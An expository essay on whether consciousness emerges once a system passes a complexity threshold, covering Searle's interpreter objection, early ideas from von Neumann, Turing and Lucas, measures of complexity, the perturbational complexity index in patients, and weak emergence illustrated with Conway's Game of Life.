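# Complexity thresholds, emergence and the observer-dependence of information in explanations of consciousness

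## The claim that consciousness appears once a system is complex enough

Many people hold the threshold claim, that a physical system becomes conscious once it processes enough information in a complex enough way, much as wetness appears when enough water molecules interact. This claim offers an answer to the question of how exactly processes in the brain cause consciousness, which the philosopher John Searle, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, called the most important question facing the biological sciences. An old objection is that information and computation exist only for someone who interprets physical states, so no amount of either, however complex, could produce the interpreter. Searle made this objection to information-based theories, and *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), by Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind, restates it for computation.

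### Four terms

In this debate, "consciousness" means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that system. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of objections to the idea of conscious digital machines, uses the example of a child who scrapes a knee. The child has broken skin and active nerve fibres, and also feels pain. That feeling is an instance of phenomenal consciousness. The definition leaves out intelligence, self-knowledge and the ability to report on one's own states. As far as the definition goes, a system could have all of these and feel nothing.

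Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, whatever the material. A person sorting a pack of cards and a computer sorting numbers in its memory carry out the same computation in different materials if they follow the same steps. Two sorters can also reach the same order by different methods. Campero and colleagues point out that functionalism therefore comes in two versions, one in which only the relation between inputs and outputs matters and one in which the method matters too. Neither version specifies how much computation is needed, so a functionalist can think that a small system running the right computation is conscious and that an enormous one running the wrong computation is not. The threshold claim is bolder, since it implies that any sufficiently complex processing will do.

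A feature is observer-relative when it holds only in relation to someone who describes, uses or interprets the thing. A banknote, for example, is money only because people treat it as money, whereas a mountain would be just as high if nobody observed it. Searle used money and mountains to explain this distinction in a January 2013 review of a book by the neuroscientist Christof Koch. The blog post *consciousness, information theory, and brain bugs* (2013) quotes the passage and complains that he applies the distinction to information too hastily. Consciousness is not observer-relative. A pain is subjective in that somebody has to have it, but it doesn't need a second person to describe it as a pain. Koch and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, answering the review in The New York Review of Books, wrote that they and Searle start from this same point.

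The last term is supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when no two things can differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* gives the example of a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to every molecule of pigment. The copy is still a forgery, because El Greco did not paint it, but its colours and shapes must match the original's, because a picture's colours cannot differ without a difference in the pigment. Theories differ on how strong this "cannot" is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* distinguishes a "cannot" that holds unconditionally from one that holds only given the actual laws of nature, and much of the later argument about emergence depends on which applies to consciousness.

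If consciousness supervenes on the physical, two beings alike in every physical detail are alike in what they feel. Supervenience is compatible with almost any view about which physical details matter, so it gives little support to the threshold claim, which treats the level of complexity alone as decisive. Supervenience also explains nothing by itself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* records an early worry that it might merely indicate that one thing determines another, without being the relation that does the determining. Even a perfect correlation between complexity and consciousness would not resolve that worry.

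### The argument in premises

Schleisman and Levin (2026), in *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, complain that researchers take it for granted that consciousness is a consequence of complexity. Written out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Brains are conscious, though their parts are not.
2. What distinguishes brains from unconscious things is complex information processing.
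3. Complex systems gain new properties at thresholds.
4. So a sufficiently complex information processor is conscious.

The argument that consciousness appears once a system is complex enough is better read as an inference to the likeliest explanation than as a proof. Crossing a threshold can produce a new property other than consciousness, as when traffic passes a certain density and a jam forms. To reach the conclusion, one has to add that consciousness is among the properties that thresholds bring, and that in the brain it comes from the complexity of the processing rather than from the chemistry or anatomy, which also set brains apart. The argument's strength depends on how well each premise holds up.

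Most of the disputants, including Searle, accept the first premise. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university course notes, summarizes his view that neural activity causes minds although no single neuron has any mentality. Integrated information theory, which Tononi developed and Koch defends, conflicts with the premise because it ties consciousness to a quantity that even very simple things can have. In a passage that Searle quotes in The New York Review of Books, Tononi attributes exactly 1 bit of consciousness to a binary photodiode, a device that only tells light from dark. If that is right, complexity can increase consciousness, but consciousness does not first appear at some late point in a world that had none.

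Critics attack the premise about what distinguishes brains in two quite different debates, one of which is empirical. Schleisman and Levin restrict themselves to human beings, whom everyone agrees to be conscious, and look for signs that consciousness varies with the complexity of the brain or of its input, but they find none that persuades them. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later described a rich inner life in print. A woman known in the literature as EG was born without a left temporal lobe, which language normally relies on heavily, yet she finished graduate school and learned Russian well enough to dream in it. They also mention a tax professional who, by their account, had roughly 5% of a brain because of hydrocephalus.

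These cases count against the idea that more complexity always means more consciousness, but they are much weaker evidence against a threshold. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, so even a twentieth of one would have more than four billion, and a defender can say that every person on the list is far above the threshold. The paper that presents these cases also raises a harder problem for this defense. Its authors know of no one who has lived to adulthood without a brainstem, and they cite evidence that structures there, which track the state of the body, have a causal relation to awareness. These structures do not support the functions that people usually call complex, such as language or deductive reasoning. If they are what matters for consciousness, premise 2 names the wrong difference. The paper also concedes that nobody has a good definition of complexity in the relevant sense.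 This is a problem for both sides, because without a definition no one can say how complex a given brain is.

The other debate about premise 2, where the objection from the interpreter arises, concerns the phrase "information processing". If a brain processes information only in the way that a banknote is money, because people treat it as such, then the premise is about how observers describe brains and other things, not about a difference between them.

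Hardly anyone rejects premise 3 outright. A tornado has features that differ in kind from those of the dust and air in it, and people can understand tornadoes fairly well without knowing any particle physics. People disagree about what sort of novelty this is, whether consciousness could be novel in the same sense, and whether the threshold is in the system or in the description someone has chosen for it. This premise connects to debates about weak emergence, in which the new property follows in principle from the low-level facts, and about whether patterns depend on an observer.

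Strong emergence, in which the new property does not follow even in principle, affects the step from the premises to the conclusion. Someone who accepts it can keep a threshold only by adding a psychophysical law, a basic law of nature that links physical states to conscious ones. Campero and colleagues note that the philosopher David Chalmers has argued for a position of this kind, that even if consciousness involves more than computational organization, a law of nature might still make the right organization sufficient for it.

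### Critical size in von Neumann, Turing and Lucas

Schleisman and Levin trace the habit of tying mind to complexity back to Aristotle and to the medieval Great Chain of Being, which ranked everything from minerals up to God. The idea of a critical level of complexity is much newer. In December 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann lectured in Illinois on machines that build other machines, and the lectures later appeared in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He began with two observations that both seem obvious but conflict with each other. A machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes, because a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it and rules for assembling it, so complication should decline with each generation. Yet living things copy themselves, and over evolutionary time they have produced descendants far more elaborate than their ancestors.

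To resolve this, he proposed a minimum level of complication. Below it, a machine can build only machines simpler than itself, while above it, a machine can build others at least as complex as itself. In the design he sketched, one device builds whatever a coded description specifies and another copies the description. He guessed that the minimum lay in the millions of elementary parts, the crudest measure he could think of, but admitted that he had no good estimate and that nobody yet knew how to measure complication. By that word he meant "the potentiality to do things", that is, how involved an object's operations are, whatever its structure. His threshold concerns reproduction, and he did not connect it with experience.

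Turing (1950) compared minds to atomic piles when he returned to an objection he credits to Lady Lovelace, that a machine can do only what we tell it to do. On this view, an idea put into a machine would have some effect and then die away, like a neutron entering a pile of less than critical size. If the pile is large enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds are subcritical, producing on average less than one idea in response to each idea they receive. A small proportion are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

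The comparison is attractive because a smooth change in one quantity, with no new ingredient, produces an abrupt change in what the system does. If each idea prompts *k* further ideas on average, one idea from outside leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … ideas, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. The total is two ideas when *k* is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. When *k* reaches 1, the total has no limit. But this is a threshold in how many ideas follow from one. It cannot also be the threshold for consciousness, because Turing estimated that most people fall below it, and most people are certainly conscious. Turing himself called the passage a recitation "tending to produce belief" and denied that it was a convincing argument.

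The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas took up Turing's analogy of the atomic pile in a 1961 paper arguing that the human mind is not a machine. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on that paper, recalled writing it in the wake of Turing's. His main argument relied on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports numerous objections to it. His remarks on complexity do not depend on that argument. He read Turing as suggesting that a qualitative difference appears above a certain level of complexity, which is more than Turing had written. Lucas granted that this might be so, and that a complicated enough machine might stop being predictable even in principle and begin to have a mind of its own. But he denied that it would still be a machine, because people could no longer understand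 the whole from the workings of its parts, and he held that they would instead have found a second way of bringing minds into the world.

Of the three, Lucas came closest to the modern threshold claim, and his paper does discuss conscious beings, though mainly their capacity to reflect on themselves. In making his concession, he also gives up the hope of explaining the new mind from its parts, which later defenders are not always willing to do. The intuition has outlasted these early versions. Veit (2022), in *Consciousness, complexity, and evolution*, says the idea that consciousness and complexity are closely related is a major reason for the popularity of integrated information theory, though he sees major shortcomings in the theory.

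### The objection from the interpreter

Searle raised the objection against that same theory. He argued that information exists only for an interpreter, someone who takes physical states to stand for something. Since an interpreter is conscious, information presupposes a conscious being and so cannot explain consciousness.

Searle's version of the objection, in The New York Review of Books, divides all information into two cases. Either a conscious experience carries it, as when someone thinks that Obama is president, or a conscious agent attributes it to something unconscious, as people do with their computers. In both cases the information depends on consciousness. Koch and Tononi accept this for information in the sense of Claude Shannon's theory of communication, where the meaning of a signal depends on the observer. They deny it for integrated information, which they define by the differences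 that make a difference to the system itself. Searle replied that the information in a smartphone or a proton is just as observer-relative. Another response to the objection is to question whether everything that uses a signal as a signal has to be conscious.

Whether information depends on an interpreter is logically separate from whether complexity suffices for consciousness, although Searle argued both points in the same letter. He first objected that integrated information is observer-relative. He then supposed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define it without an observer and read it off from the physics of a system, and he asked why such a system should feel anything. He called this his deepest objection, and it does not depend on the first. Even if information were as objective as the height of a mountain, and a system held any amount of it in any arrangement, complexity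 might still not suffice for consciousness.

Consciousness could also depend on a threshold of physical complexity even if every statement about the brain's information were observer-relative. An atomic pile goes critical at a certain size whether or not anyone interprets the neutrons, and consciousness might depend in a similar way on how many neurons a brain has and how they act on one another. Searle could accept a threshold of that kind, since he thinks that the causal powers of brains produce minds. A defender of the threshold claim could therefore replace "information processing" in premise 2 with "physical organization". This would narrow the conclusion to systems that share the relevant physical organization of brains, excluding a machine that matched a brain only in the complexity of its information processing.

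## What complexity measures, and the thresholds found in human brains

Complexity can be measured on several scales, which rank the same objects in different orders. Some measure how hard a signal is to predict, some how long a description it needs, and some how much the parts of a system depend on one another. The claim that consciousness arises above a threshold of complexity means something different on each scale, and on some of them it is plainly false.

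### Four measures of complexity

Shannon entropy, the central quantity in Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, measures how uncertain a receiver is about the next symbol before it arrives. If a source produces symbol *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, its entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where the sum runs over all the symbols that the source can produce. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none at all. Strictly, entropy belongs to a source with a range of possible outputs. To give an entropy to a single string, one has to treat the string as a sample, for instance by counting how often each digit occurs in it.

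Kolmogorov complexity, which Andrei Kolmogorov defined in the 1960s, measures a single string by the length of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. A string of a million zeros needs only a very short program. Most strings of a million zeros and ones need a program about as long as themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten digits shorter than itself. Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, because confirming that a program is the shortest would require knowing which shorter programs ever stop, and no procedure can determine that for every program.

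Researchers who work with real signals therefore use a substitute they can calculate, usually Lempel-Ziv complexity, which also underlies common methods of file compression. Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, describe it as the number of unique patterns, which may differ in length, in a string of zeros and ones. In the standard version, one reads the string from left to right and cuts it into phrases. A phrase continues for as long as it repeats something that began earlier in the string, and it ends with the first digit that breaks the repetition. The score is the number of phrases.

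Three strings of sixteen digits show how these measures differ. One is constant, one alternates, and one is irregular, like a typical series of coin tosses.

| String | Entropy per digit | Short description | Lempel-Ziv phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | 0 bits | "0, sixteen times" | 2 |
| 0101010101010101 | 1 bit | "01, eight times" | 3 |
| 0110100011101001 | 1 bit | little shorter than the string | 6 |

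The six phrases of the irregular string are 0, 1, 10, 100, 0111 and 01001. Entropy calculated from single digits does not distinguish this string from the alternating one, since each has eight zeros and eight ones. The other two measures do, and the difference grows with length. An alternating string has three phrases however long it is, while a million coin tosses would give roughly 50,000 phrases.

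All three measures are highest for random signals, because they rise as a signal becomes harder to predict or compress, and a random signal has no regularities to exploit. A screen with a million pixels, each black or white at random, carries a million bits per frame. A film of a face on the same screen carries far fewer, because neighbouring pixels tend to match and each frame resembles the next. If consciousness appeared above some level of entropy or incompressibility, television static would be a better candidate for it than almost anything with structure. The threshold therefore cannot simply be a larger amount of information, whether or not information depends on an interpreter.

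In 1994 Tononi and two other neuroscientists, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman, proposed a measure that avoids this result. Their neural complexity is low for random activity and also fairly low for uniform activity. It uses mutual information, the number of bits that the state of one group of elements gives about the state of another. For groups A and B, this is *H*(A) + *H*(B) − *H*(A, B). To find the neural complexity of a system with *n* elements, one separates a group of *k* elements from the rest and works out the mutual information between the two sides. One averages this over every group of that size, and then adds up the averages for all sizes from 1 to *n*/2:

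*C* = Σₖ ⟨*MI*(group of *k*; the rest)⟩

Suppose a system has four elements, each on or off. If a separate coin toss sets each element, no group gives any information about the others and *C* is 0. If one coin toss sets all four, so that they always match, there is 1 bit of mutual information whether the system is divided into one and three or into two and two, so *C* is 1 + 1 = 2. Now suppose the elements form two matching pairs, with a separate coin toss for each pair. A single element still shares 1 bit with the rest. The halves of a two-and-two division share 0 bits if the division keeps the pairs together and 2 bits if it splits them, which averages 1.33 over the three possible divisions. *C* is then 2.33, higher than for the other two arrangements.

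This is the intended pattern, with the peak between noise and uniformity. But the two pairs are independent of each other, and one could fairly call them two systems. The average can be high even when a system consists of two independent parts, which is one reason to look at the weakest division instead, as Tononi's later measure, integrated information, does.

### What the measures depend on

Researchers have to choose variables before they can calculate complexity. For a brain, these might be the firing of single neurons, the voltages at the scalp or the flow of blood, and the three may not rank two brains in the same order. Researchers also have to choose a grain, the level of detail at which they tell states apart. The alternating string has 1 bit of entropy per digit. Read in pairs, it is the single symbol "01" repeated eight times, and its entropy is zero. If they sampled only every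 second digit, it would look constant. Lempel-Ziv complexity, in this form, needs zeros and ones, but brain voltages vary continuously, so researchers also have to choose a threshold for converting them, and a different threshold would produce a different string. Breyton and colleagues set theirs at three standard deviations for their recordings of brain waves.

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on a reference machine, the computer that runs the program. One can run any program on a different general-purpose computer by putting a translator in front of it, so by a well-known theorem, a string's complexity on two such computers differs by at most the length of a translator, however long the string is. If the string has a million digits and the translator a few thousand, the choice of computer hardly matters. But for a string of sixteen digits it matters more than anything else, because one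 could build a computer that prints 0110100011101001 in response to a single short instruction. On that computer, the irregular string would be the simplest of the three.

*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) concludes that there is no objective notion of complexity, because the complexity of a behaviour depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. Bennett treats the world as a set of states and a vocabulary as a collection of facts, each of which holds in certain states. The complexity of a behaviour is the smallest number of facts from the vocabulary needed to specify it. In an example adapted from the paper, fact *a* holds in states 1, 2 and 4, and fact *b* holds in states 1, 3 and 4. Singling out states 1 and 4 requires both facts, so the complexity is 2. If the vocabulary gains a third fact, *c*, that holds only in states 1 and 4, the complexity falls to 1. In what Bennett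 calls the absence of abstraction, the vocabulary has a fact for every possible set of states. Every behaviour then has a description of length 1, so all behaviours are equally simple.

The proof needs a small repair. Under Bennett's definitions, two descriptions are equivalent only if exactly the same longer descriptions contain them. The pair of *a* and *b* is therefore not equivalent to *c*, although the pair and *c* hold in the same states. The proof of the complexity result works if descriptions instead count as equivalent whenever they hold in the same states.

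The argument is then correct, but it proves less than its conclusion suggests. A dictionary with a separate word for every possible book would make every book one word long, but nobody would infer that a novel is no more complex than a shopping list. The argument also assumes that the unlimited vocabulary is the objective one, which can reasonably be disputed. The laws of physics relate a small number of quantities, such as mass, charge and distance, and most sets of states correspond to nothing in those laws. Someone who thinks that some properties are objectively more fundamental than others can say that an objective description uses the fundamental ones. On that view, some behaviours really are more complex than others.

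Bennett's treatment of realistic cases supports the more modest conclusion that complexity is relative to a vocabulary, roughly as speed is relative to a frame of reference. A car has one speed relative to the road and another relative to a passing train, whoever is watching. Bennett assumes that actual vocabularies are finite, because a bounded region holds a finite amount of information, and complexities do differ in a finite vocabulary. A vocabulary also does not have to belong to a mind. His examples of sources include a laptop and the system in which an organism's cognition takes place. This relativity is milder than that of money, but defenders of the threshold claim still have to say which vocabulary matters for consciousness, and why.

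### The perturbational complexity index

The best evidence for a numerical threshold comes from neurologists who wanted to know whether patients who cannot respond are conscious. Casali and a team that included Tononi introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI) in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (2013). It is based on the idea that consciousness needs a cortex whose regions act on one another but do different things. To test for this, the researchers stimulate the cortex and measure how complex its response is.

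A coil against the head gives a short magnetic pulse, which induces an electric field in the cortex below. Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the response over the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat this about 150 to 250 times and average the results. From the average they estimate where in the cortex the currents arose, and they test statistically which of them the pulse produced. They record the results in a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment, marking 1 where the response is significant and 0 elsewhere. They compress the grid by the Lempel-Ziv method and normalise the result by the grid's entropy, which depends on its share of ones, so that a grid does not get a low score merely because it has few ones. Scores range from near 0 for a very simple response to near 1 for a very complex one.

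The averaging largely cancels out activity that varies at random from one pulse to the next, so a high score requires a response that spreads widely, differs from place to place and recurs with each pulse. A score can be low because the response stays local or because it is nearly the same everywhere. One volunteer scored 0.51 awake, but 0.21 and 0.23 in deep sleep. During sleep, a weak pulse produced a brief response close to the coil, while a stronger one produced a slow wave across much of the cortex. The wave was large but nearly uniform, so it compressed well.

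Casali and colleagues made 208 such measurements in 52 people, 32 of them healthy and 20 with brain injuries. The injured included patients in a vegetative state, who open their eyes but show only reflexes, and minimally conscious patients, who show some purposeful behaviour, though not reliably. Two others had locked-in syndrome. They were aware but could barely move, and communicated by moving their eyes up and down.

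| State | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Deep sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Anaesthesia with midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Anaesthesia with propofol | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Anaesthesia with xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Lighter sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recovered from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
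| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

No healthy person scored below 0.44 when fully awake or above 0.31 when unconscious. The result held for five stimulation sites and for pulses of very different strength. Such a clean separation is unusual for a measurement on the living brain. But all six lightly sedated volunteers scored between 0.31 and 0.44, as did a volunteer who was just falling asleep, at 0.39. The same person scored 0.46 in a later stage of sleep and reported a dream on waking. The index seems to rise gradually as people become more conscious, so the scores are not evidence that anything switches on at a particular value.

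The cut-off that clinicians use, 0.31, comes from a larger study that Silvia Casarotto and colleagues published in 2016. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) summarizes its results. In a benchmark group of healthy people and brain-injured patients who could communicate, the cut-off separated conscious from unconscious states without error. The conscious states included dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, in which people do not react to their surroundings but may later describe vivid experiences, so the index does not simply measure responsiveness.

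The 2016 team then applied the cut-off to 81 patients. *Revolutionizing treatment for disorders of consciousness*, a 2024 review, reports that 38 were in a minimally conscious state and 43 in a vegetative state. The index exceeded 0.31 in 94.7% of the minimally conscious patients. Of the vegetative patients, 13 gave no measurable response to the pulse, 21 gave a simple one, and 9 scored above the cut-off although they had shown no sign of awareness at the bedside. The researchers knew the later outcomes of eight of these nine patients, six of whom had progressed to a minimally conscious state.

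Sinitsyn and colleagues repeated the test with 24 patients in Moscow, using the same equipment and cut-off. Eleven of twelve minimally conscious patients scored above the cut-off, a sensitivity of 92%. Four of eleven vegetative patients also did, with scores from 0.45 to 0.56. Six months later, one of these four had become minimally conscious, two had not improved, and the outcome for the fourth was unknown. Two members of the 2016 team took part, one of them in the analysis, so the replication was not wholly independent, though the analysts did not know the patients' diagnoses. The study is small, but its results are consistent with the earlier ones.

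The index is meant to identify patients like the vegetative ones with high scores, but nobody can check whether it is right about them. Sinitsyn and colleagues think it simplest to assume that these patients have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour does not reveal. That is a sensible working assumption in a hospital, where missing a conscious patient would be a terrible mistake, but it is limited as evidence. A patient who later wakes up may not have been conscious on the day of the test, and one who never responds can't report whether they were. Low scores may also mislead, because a pulse over damaged tissue may produce no response even if the rest of the cortex works well. Half of the Moscow patients received pulses at only one site, so some of their scores may be too low.

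The index has kept its standing in recent work. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a 2026 review by an expert group, still contrasts the widespread, complex responses of minimally conscious patients with the simple, local ones of vegetative patients, and describes PCI as the measure developed to quantify this difference. Researchers now mainly want a more practical method. The pulse requires special equipment and hours of work, so Breyton and colleagues looked for signs of the same complexity in the brain's resting activity.

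The study used recordings of 15 volunteers, awake and under anaesthesia, with five people for each of three drugs. The Lempel-Ziv complexity of resting activity separated waking from anaesthesia in all five people given propofol but in only three of the five given xenon, although PCI had separated all five xenon subjects. Fluidity, the paper's measure of how much the pattern of correlations between electrodes changes over time, separated the two states in all ten of these people. Its results under ketamine were inconsistent, and in one volunteer it was higher under the drug than in waking. With groups this small, it is too early to say that any of these measures can replace PCI. The xenon results show that the complexity of a brain's resting signal and the complexity of its response to a pulse are different quantities.

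### The cerebellum, psychedelics and critical dynamics

None of this supports a threshold based on size alone. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds about 69 billion neurons, four-fifths of the brain's total. People who lose much of it, or who grow up without one, have trouble with balance, speech and fine movement, and often with some kinds of thinking, but they remain conscious. If the four billion neurons in a twentieth of a brain were enough for consciousness, the cerebellum would have many times the number needed, yet a person's consciousness hardly seems to depend on it.

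The usual reply is that the cerebellum has the wrong wiring. Its circuits are nearly uniform and run largely in parallel, with little exchange between them, so a measure such as neural complexity should give it a low value for its size. This reply is good and fits the PCI results, but it replaces a claim about amounts with a claim about arrangement. The cases also show only that the rest of the brain can be conscious without the cerebellum. Because the cerebellum cannot report anything, they leave open whether it has some experience of its own, although few people find that likely.

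Psychedelic drugs such as LSD and psilocybin make the brain's resting signals more diverse than in ordinary waking, as measured by Lempel-Ziv complexity. If that measure tracked how conscious a person is, people on LSD would be more conscious than everyone else. Some users would agree, but they may mean that their experience is richer, stranger or less orderly, which is different from having more of the property that sleepers lose. Researchers who combined psilocybin with the magnetic pulse found no matching rise in the complexity of the response. Either the drug changes what people experience without changing their level of consciousness, or PCI is insensitive to changes above the normal range. Researchers cannot tell which from the recordings, because no one has an independent way to measure a level of consciousness higher than normal.

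Work on critical dynamics suggests that a threshold may be the wrong way to describe the relation between complexity and consciousness. A system is critical when it is at the boundary between order and disorder. Turing's atomic pile reaches a comparable boundary at its critical size, where cascades of all sizes occur. Some neuroscientists think the brain regulates itself to stay near such a boundary.

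Breyton and colleagues built a model of 84 brain regions, each of which can be in a state of high or low activity, with connections taken from a scan of one healthy person. They varied the strength of the connections and the amount of noise. When the connections were weak, the regions acted more or less independently. Strong connections locked them into a stable pattern. Between these extremes, the model produced irregular cascades of activity that often returned to similar patterns. A simulated pulse had a large effect only in this middle range, raising the complexity of the activity up to fivefold at a connection strength of about 0.55 but hardly changing it far from that value.

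In this model, the complexity of the response to a pulse rises as interactions strengthen, then falls. A claim that consciousness appears once interactions pass a certain strength would therefore be wrong for half of the range. One could still set a minimum for the complexity of the response. But the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the model's resting activity jumps as the connections pass the same working point and stays high beyond it, where the pulse has little effect, so the two measures give opposite results there. Criticality is also not enough for consciousness, unless one accepts that a magnet becomes conscious at the temperature where it is about to lose its magnetism.

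### From a cut-off in patients to a cause

PCI might reliably identify conscious people without measuring what makes them conscious. Doctors similarly treat a body temperature above 38 °C as a sign of infection. That cut-off is useful, even though the heat does not cause the infection and an inanimate object can be just as warm without being infected.

The method goes beyond correlation because the pulse is an intervention, which can show that activity in one part of the cortex causes activity in others. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (2026) notes that activity with a similar structure can occur in conscious and unconscious states, and argues that a perturbation reveals how activity spreads and reintegrates, which recordings at rest do not show. But showing that the complexity of this interaction causes consciousness would require changing the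 complexity alone, leaving the rest of the brain as it was, and seeing whether consciousness changed too. Sleep, anaesthetics and injuries do not provide this test because they change many things at once.

Brief silences in cortical neurons, rather than low complexity, might cause the loss of consciousness. Sinitsyn and colleagues cite evidence that, after severe injury, these neurons tend to fall silent for a moment after receiving an input, which cuts the response short. If the silences abolished consciousness by some means other than lowering complexity, low complexity would be a by-product of them. Bennett gives a similar explanation for why simple hypotheses tend to predict new data well. He argues that the hypotheses that rule out the least are the good predictors, and that evolution and engineering favour vocabularies that can express them briefly. Simplicity therefore accompanies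 successful prediction without causing it.

Casali and colleagues can reply that PCI fell in the same way in sleep and under three drugs that act on the brain by different mechanisms. An accidental correlate of consciousness would be less likely to appear in every case. The silences may well appear in every case too, since the low-complexity patients respond to the pulse much as healthy people do in sleep and under anaesthesia. But silencing neurons is also a way of reducing complexity, so these aren't obviously rival explanations. The fairest reading is that consciousness in humans depends on something about how cortical regions interact, and that PCI measures either that or something closely related.

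Even on the more favourable reading, the number would not carry over to other systems. PCI is normalised, so it does not grow with brain size, and a small network could in principle match a large one. The figure of 0.31 depends on a particular coil, a window of 300 milliseconds, a statistical test and the layout of the human cortex. Researchers calibrated it on people who could say afterwards whether they had been conscious. An animal or a device might have no such benchmark group, and without one researchers could not tell which number marks the boundary, or whether one exists.

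A pseudo-random number generator would also pass a general version of the test. It is a few lines of code that turn a starting number into a long stream of patternless digits. Changing the starting number slightly changes the whole stream. The change is the same every time one repeats it, so averaging does not remove it, and the Lempel-Ziv method can't compress it. If the changed digits were laid out in a grid, the score would be close to 1, well above that of any human in these studies. Few people would conclude that the generator is conscious. Defenders of the threshold claim can reasonably reply that complexity counts only in a system that is already organized like a brain, but then the organization explains much of what the claim used complexity to explain.

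Veit proposes an evolutionary notion of complexity, based on how difficult a problem an animal has to solve in its life. An animal with many moving parts and several senses can do many things, and its needs conflict, since time spent feeding is time not spent hiding or finding a mate. Veit calls this problem of trade-offs "pathological complexity" and suggests that consciousness evolved to solve it, around the time of the Cambrian explosion more than 500 million years ago. Television static and number generators have no such problem, so the proposal avoids counting noise as complex. It also ties the scale to survival and reproduction, and an animal's success at these doesn't depend on who describes it, though a biologist still has to decide how finely to divide up the animal's options.

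Veit's proposal gives a reason why consciousness might have appeared when it did, which a threshold such as 0.31 does not. But plants and bacteria face trade-offs too, so he also has to show at what point the problem becomes hard enough and that solving it involves experience. Unconscious machinery might have evolved to solve even the hardest version, so Searle's question of why such a system should feel anything remains open.

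## Weak emergence, and whether consciousness could be an example of it

When asked why a complex system should feel anything, defenders of the threshold claim can return to the comparison with wetness. Nobody thinks wetness needs a special law of nature, and perhaps consciousness doesn't need one either. Wetness is weakly emergent, so this answer works only if consciousness could be weakly emergent too.

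### Definitions by surprise and by simulation

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a high-level phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern the level below. In the standard examples, someone who knew every fact about the parts and could reason without limit could still deduce the phenomenon. If even that person could not deduce it, the phenomenon is strongly emergent.

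What counts as unexpected varies from person to person, and Chalmers himself once wrote that emergence is a psychological property. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines weak emergence without referring to surprise. On this definition, a property is weakly emergent if one can derive it from a system's starting state, the rules for its parts and any outside influences, but only by simulating the system, which means applying the rules step by step. Bedau means this as a claim about the system, not about human limits, since even a being that could calculate at any speed would have to go through the steps.

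The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows how these definitions differ. The game takes place on an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each step a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three are. All the cells change at once. Here is a pattern called a glider, with live cells in black:

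| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ○●○○ | ○○○○ | ○○○○ | ○○○○ | ○○○○ |
| Row 2 | ○○●○ | ●○●○ | ○○●○ | ○●○○ | ○○●○ |
| Row 3 | ●●●○ | ○●●○ | ●○●○ | ○○●● | ○○○● |
| Row 4 | ○○○○ | ○●○○ | ○●●○ | ○●●○ | ○●●● |

At the start, the live cell in row 1 has only one live neighbour, so it dies. The second cell in row 4 is dead but touches all three live cells in row 3, so it comes alive. Going through the other cells in the same way gives the rest of the table. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further right.

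No cell has moved, and the rules contain nothing about movement. But the rules are the same everywhere, so on an otherwise empty grid the cycle must repeat for ever. After a million steps the glider will be 250,000 cells lower and 250,000 cells further right.

Few people who read the rules would expect a travelling shape, so the glider is weakly emergent on Chalmers's definition. It isn't weakly emergent on Bedau's, because anyone who has run the game for four steps can work out the glider's position at any later time by simple division. A different pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, meets both definitions. It grows irregularly, throws off gliders, and settles down only after 1,103 steps. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run the game. Bedau admits he has no proof of this. But one can build a general-purpose computer out of patterns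 in the game, so no method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down.

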